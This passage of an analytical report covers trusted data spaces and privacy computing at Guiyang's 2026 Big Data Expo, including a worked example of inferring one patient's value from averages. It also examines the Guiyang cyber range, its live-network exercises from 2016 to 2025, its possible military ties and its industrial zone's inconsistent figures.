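4. **Computation.** The company sends its program to the hospital, which runs it on the records and returns only the result. For an AI model, the hospital can train a copy locally and send back the changes to the model's numerical settings.
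5. **Records of use.** The system logs who ran what and when, so the hospital can check for misuse and charge for use.

Privacy computing means computing without handing over readable data. Tao Lifeng, who heads that business at Anheng, distinguished two approaches in the same set of Guiyang Daily interviews. In the distributed approach, data stay on the members' own machines, as in the example. In the centralized approach, members encrypt their data and send them to a protected environment for processing. Tao called performance the main bottleneck and said that centralizing the data could relieve it. But the hospital's encrypted data would then leave its own systems, and the export rules would matter again if the environment were abroad.

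### The sessions of 29 August 2026

Two sessions on the second day of the 2026 Expo covered trusted data spaces. At the session on AI, vice-governor Luo Qiang said that trust has to come before AI and security before intelligence. Chen Jiachun of the Internet Society of China thought that data spaces had moved from proof of concept to use in several places, but combining them with AI was still at an early stage. He recommended developing standards first. Panels discussed farming, energy, manufacturing, tourism and finance, and the organizers published a collection of cases, as 许 and 李 reported. Their account of the session includes no failed projects or independent tests.

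China Southern Power Grid, a state-owned electricity company, organized the other session, which was about energy. The company's data space combines electricity, carbon and weather data into products for training AI, and companies in five southern provinces use these products, according to 何 (2026), *“数据创造价值”正从宏观叙事走向务实落地*. Zhang Wang of the National Data Administration told the session that data spaces were making progress in more than 20 sectors.

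Participants also released the second edition of a specification for evaluating how trustworthy a data space is and began research on a national set of indicators, according to Xinhua's report on the energy session (2026). This work may prove more useful than the count of sectors. Organizations are already using data spaces while experts are still working out how to measure how trustworthy they are.

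### "Usable but not visible"

Vendors often describe privacy computing as "usable but not visible" (可用不可见). According to 卢's interview with Liu Bo, however, Anheng applies the phrase only to its most sensitive tier of data. Liu also said the company was helping to build a cross-border data space for Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao, but did not say which export route its users take.

The technique addresses a danger Tao pointed out, that a buyer with a copy of a dataset can duplicate and resell it without limit. If the research company never receives the hospital's records, it cannot resell them, and a thief who breaks into the company will not find them. But attackers can still break into the hospital, and a dishonest employee can still copy its files.

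Results can also reveal data the system is meant to hide. Suppose the company may ask only for averages. It learns that the average blood sugar of ten patients is 6.5, and that the average without one particular patient is 6.0. The ten values add up to 65 and the remaining nine to 54, so the company can work out, without seeing any individual record, that the missing patient's value is 11, high enough to suggest diabetes. A careful operator can refuse queries about small or overlapping groups, or add small random errors to the answers, which makes them less accurate. AI models can leak details of their training data in a similar way.

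Tao claimed that keeping data in place avoids the security and privacy problems that arise once the data leave, and that privacy computing lowers the cost of compliance. It may well lower the cost of some duties, such as supervising how a recipient stores data. Most duties remain, however, because the law regulates the use of personal information as well as its disclosure. The hospital still needs a legal ground for the study, and Article 6 of the Personal Information Protection Law still requires a clear purpose and the least possible effect on the patient. Patients keep their rights to see and correct their data, and the hospital must still assess risks and report leaks.

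Tao also argued that compliance is hard to judge because nobody can say whether a medical record belongs to the patient, the doctor or the hospital. Unclear ownership may complicate a sale, but the main privacy duties do not depend on ownership. They fall on whoever decides why and how to use the information, which in the example is at least the hospital. The research company shares those duties if it helps to decide.

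Responsibility is harder to settle when several members are involved. If the hospital approves a query, the operator's software fails to block a revealing answer, and the company misuses that answer, each can blame the others. In its August 2025 call for model cases, the National Data Administration was still asking companies for good examples of how to divide such liability. A log of every query would help establish what happened, but the members would still need a contract, and perhaps a court, to decide who pays.

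## The Guiyang range and its attack-defense exercises

Alongside the forum discussions on protecting data, Guiyang has held exercises in which teams of hackers attack working systems to test their defenses. The first took place in 2016, and the city has since built a cyber range to support them.

### Ranges, live-network exercises and contests

A cyber range is a practice ground for cybersecurity. *Downrange* (2022), Dakota Cary's survey of Chinese ranges for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that most ranges consist of virtual machines, which are programs that imitate whole computers. The operator can add machines cheaply and choose how they connect, what software they run and what defenses they have. A few ranges use real hardware to copy a particular network. A trainee can crash a hospital's simulated server without harming patients, and the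 staff can restore it and start again.

In a live-network exercise, supervised teams attack systems in actual use, such as a hospital's server, to test how secure the systems are and how well staff protect them. The security company Qi'anxin described the method in a 2019 guide for organizers, *紫队视角下的实战攻防演习组织*. These exercises can reveal problems that would not show up in a copy of the system, such as a forgotten server or an administrator who ignores warnings, but a mistake can also interrupt a real service.

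A hacking contest ranks teams by their results. It can use puzzles, a range or live networks, so one event may be both a contest and an exercise. The yearly event in neighbouring Yunnan, for example, began in 2015 with penetration tests and matches in which teams attacked each other while defending their own machines. It later moved to range exercises and then to live networks, according to Kunming Daily's *云南省信息通信网络安全实网攻防演练在昆举行* (2026). The 2026 edition was both a live-network exercise and a skills contest.

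By August 2025, Guiyang's range had hosted eight live-network exercises, a contest called the Guiyang Cup and a series of training events, according to 环球网's *贵阳大数据安全产业示范区* (2025), an article supplied by the Expo's executive committee. Cary instead described a "Big Data Cybersecurity Competition" held every year since the range's first year of operation. But Cary's endnote cites a notice about the 2021 live-network exercise, so the "competition" is probably the live-network exercise series under another name.

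### How the range developed

In early 2016, Guiyang adopted a "1+1+3+N" security plan. It called for one pilot city for cybersecurity, one national-level range, three centres (for innovation, practical applications and government supervision) and an open-ended number of technical platforms (顾, *抢数字新机 开发展新局*, 2023). The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, named Guiyang a pilot city in April 2017, according to China Daily's *2017 in review* (2018).

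Accounts of when the range opened differ by about two years. Cary wrote that construction began in 2015 and that the facility opened in 2016. *Guiyang outlines cybersecurity plan* (Yang and Zhang, 2017) reported that vice mayor Xu Hao told journalists on 23 May 2017 that Guiyang had achieved the plan's first item by becoming a pilot city, and that he described the second as establishing a security-testing site. The provincial government's website dated the range's unveiling to May 2018 and announced in November that the first stage was in place (*Nation's first big data security range serves in Guiyang*, 2018). By then the first two exercises had produced what the website called a "prototype" of the range. Most likely, some of the buildings opened for exercises in 2016 and the range itself followed in 2018.

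It is also unclear whether the Cyberspace Administration formally awarded the range its national title. Cary wrote that the agency designated the facility as the National Big Data Cyber Range after two years of successful operation. The source is a Guizhou Daily article on the agency's website about the November 2018 exercise. The article is good evidence that the agency published the title, but weaker evidence that it formally decided to award it. The agency's website also carried a 2019 Science and Technology Daily article with a headline about an upgrade to the range.

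In 2018 the range combined simulated, virtual and real targets. Cary, citing a publication linked to the industry ministry, added that it could imitate the specialized computers that control factories and power systems. According to the executive committee's article, the range now has a "core resource library" and five platforms. The article names four of the platforms, which are for live-network exercises, training, product testing and support services, but does not describe the library's contents.

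The range belongs to the Big Data Security Industry Demonstration Zone, a business park that the city began in 2017 in its Economic and Technological Development Zone. A state-owned company, Guizhou Shu'anhui, operates the park. Of the park's five planned areas, the committee described only the range as finished and in use by August 2025.

### The exercises from 2016 to 2025

The first exercise took place at the end of 2016, around the time the legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law. It targeted the city's real network, according to the Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Big data security industry thrives in GETDZ* (2021). This was early for China. Qi'anxin counted only a few participating organizations in the national live-network exercise of 2016, compared with more than a hundred in 2019.

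A second exercise followed in November 2017. The third ran from 21 to 27 November 2018 and was the first after the range's unveiling. The development zone planned to strengthen the range by working with companies that run key infrastructure, and hoped to hold exercises regularly.

The best-documented exercise began on 17 May 2021 and aimed to find weaknesses in digital defenses and improve the city's network security, according to *Guiyang holds big data and network security drill* (2021). China Daily (2023) described an awards meeting on 25 May for an exercise in which 20 teams tested 30 institutions on the real network. The institutions worked in finance, transport, medical care, education, public services and other fields. They were spread across all nine of Guizhou's cities and prefectures, so the target had grown from one city to the whole province.

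China Daily did not give the year of that meeting, and the web page is from December 2023, but the meeting most likely took place in 2021. The event's name, "elite confrontation drill", matches the Chinese name of the 2021 exercise in Cary's endnotes. The municipal government dated that exercise to 17–24 May, which would put the awards on the day after it ended.

It is unclear how often the exercises took place after that. The notice of May 2021 said Guiyang had held five since 2016, possibly including the new one. The executive committee counted eight by August 2025. Yearly exercises from 2016 to 2024 would have totaled nine, so at least one year probably passed without one.

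The organizers have published little about the rules. Qi'anxin's definition requires supervision, and the city and its development zone evidently backed the exercises. But it is not clear who authorized the attacks on each institution, what the teams were not allowed to attack, or who could stop an attack that went wrong. These details matter when the targets include medical institutions.

The published results are just as limited. For the exercise with 30 institutions, they give only the number of teams and targets, the sectors, and the fact that the best participants won awards. They don't include how many flaws the participants found or how many the institutions repaired. Organizers could publish totals and repair rates without much risk, though they have good reason to keep individual flaws secret, since a list of unrepaired ones would help criminals. Qi'anxin reported that in the national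 exercises, direct attacks from the internet still generally worked in 2017, but by 2018 defenders had become much better at detecting and tracing attackers. Without comparable findings for Guiyang, there is no way to tell whether its defenses improved from one exercise to the next.

The executive committee nevertheless claimed, without defining the term, that the city had created a "Guiyang model" of live-network exercises and set an example for the country. The 2018 notice described exercises that "set a city as the target", so the term probably means testing the working networks of a whole city rather than one company's networks or a replica. There is good evidence that Guiyang started early, but not that it influenced other places. Qi'anxin credited national regulators with promoting such exercises from 2016 on, and other provinces may have followed the regulators rather than Guiyang.

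### Links with the Expo

The 2016, 2017 and 2018 exercises took place in the last months of the year, about half a year after the Expo. The closest link to the Expo in 2018 was the range's unveiling in May. The Expo ran from 26 to 29 May that year, according to a later review in Guiyang Daily, but the provincial website gave only the month of the unveiling, so the two events may not have coincided.

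In 2021 the organizers deliberately connected the exercise and the Expo. The notice of 18 May said the exercise would last until the end of the Expo, with a display of security products and forums at the fair itself. The municipal government's account, written in June, said the exercise ended on 24 May, two days before the Expo opened. This account is more reliable on the end date because it was written after the event. The exercise therefore took place before the fair, as a prelude to it, at the demonstration zone.

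A photograph in the municipal account shows visitors in the zone during the 2021 exercise. At the 2024 Expo, Guizhou Shu'anhui planned a booth where visitors could learn about the park, its services and its partner companies. It also planned to launch an initiative for companies to build and share industry scenarios for the range, according to China Daily's *GETDZ big data company shines at expo* (2024). A shared scenario might let a small hospital practise on a model network that it could not afford to build. These plans date from the opening day and do not show how many companies joined. Visitors could look at products and premises but would have learned little about how well the tested institutions had defended themselves.

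### Defense or rehearsal for attack?

In 2018 the provincial government's website described the range as a place to improve attack and defense skills, test technologies and products, and protect the growth of the data industry. The municipal government said regular exercises had become important for developing the zone's security industry.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents*, written with several universities, warned of a severe shortage of specialists and listed competitions among the ways to train them. Guizhou has expanded such training. The province's "Wangxin Cup" has drawn more than 3,000 entrants over eight years, and a provincial education centre has trained more than 5,000 people from over 30 organizations, according to Guizhou Daily's *贵州加快体系和能力建设 以高水平网络安全护航高质量发展* (2026). The article does not connect these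 programmes with the Guiyang range, so the number of people trained at the range itself cannot be determined from these figures.

Cary's report credits the range with giving students practical experience and a place to earn certificates. But Cary also chose it as one of five ranges with "demonstrable ties to the military or security services". In Cary's view, ranges let soldiers and civilians train together and let attackers rehearse on copies of their targets.

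The evidence of the Guiyang range's military ties is rather indirect. According to Cary, China's defense industry agency praised the range on its website for Guiyang's commitment to military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and skills between the armed forces and civilian organizations. But the article Cary cites is from December 2017, months before the range was unveiled, and its headline credits Guizhou's big data strategy with results in military-civil fusion without naming the range. A magazine linked to the industry ministry mentioned that the range contributed to "national offensive and defensive exercises", but these could be the civilian exercises that Qi'anxin described. Cary cites a company executive who said that military teams had competed at a range in Chengdu, but the profile of the Guiyang range identifies no military participants.

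The provincial government's 2018 article is stronger evidence. In it, the government said the development zone would combine "strategy, campaign and tactics" and turn the range into a national facility that was also "civil-military". Strategy, campaign and tactics are the levels at which armed forces plan a war. This supports Cary's claim about cooperation, at least as an official aim, but no public account shows that the armed forces went on to use the range.

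It is harder to establish that the range is used to rehearse attacks. A range that imitates the controls of a power station can help an attacker prepare, but the station's own engineers need the same equipment to practise defending it. Cary also pointed to a 2019 publication from the facility about using AI to plan attacks, but noted that it lacked details of how this would work. The report concedes that technical specifics about the range "are hard to find". Better evidence would be a copy of a foreign network, a contract with a military unit or a list of the range's users. Without any of these, rehearsal is only a reasonable possibility.

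Later events have not settled the question. On 5 September 2026, a week after that year's Expo, Guiyang hosted a cybersecurity forum whose theme included "network national defense". The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, was one of the three hosts, and its electronic warfare college led the organization, according to 贵阳网's *来了19名院士！贵州昨天办了场高端论坛* (2026). Civilian researchers and companies also took part, so the forum was a clear case of military-civil cooperation in the city. However, earlier editions were held in Beijing, Hefei and elsewhere, and 贵阳网 did not mention the range. The executive committee's 2025 article instead suggests a civilian focus, since its plans for the zone are commercial: more tenants, a data centre and joint research with Guangzhou on encryption.

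### The industrial zone's figures

The published figures for the zone around the range seem to show a steep decline, though the zone should show some results if one of the range's purposes is to attract companies.

| Account | Companies and organizations | Economic result |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal government, June 2021 | More than 120 companies and organizations attracted | More than 1.8 billion yuan of output value in 2020 |
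| 顾, May 2023 | 68 companies brought in | Not given |
| Executive committee, August 2025 | 81 companies brought in since the start | 400 million yuan in total operating revenue |

The earlier and 2025 figures almost certainly measure different things, because the 2025 figure for companies is cumulative and a cumulative count cannot fall from 120 to 81. The earlier figure also included "authoritative organizations", and perhaps companies that had signed agreements without moving in.

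The financial figures also measure different things, since output value is what companies produce and operating revenue is what they earn from sales. The two should be fairly close for most companies, so this alone would hardly explain a gap of more than four to one. A difference in coverage is a more likely explanation. The 2020 figure was for the zone's "big data security industry", which may have included business outside the park, while the 2025 figure was for the park's total revenue. The reported size of the zone varies too. In 2023, 顾 gave the core area as 1,186 mu, or about 79 hectares, but the executive committee gave the total planned area as 396 mu, or about 26 hectares.

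The figures therefore do not prove either growth or decline since 2020. In its own data series, the executive committee reported that revenue rose 13.2% in a year. It also reported that only 12 companies had revenue above 5 million yuan, so most tenants were very small.

The official targets have become more modest. In 2021 the city and the development zone wanted a security industry worth 10 billion yuan, with 100 major companies. By 2025 the park's target was revenue of more than 1 billion yuan in 2027. Meeting that target would require much faster growth, because 400 million yuan growing at 13.2% a year would reach only about 580 million in three years.
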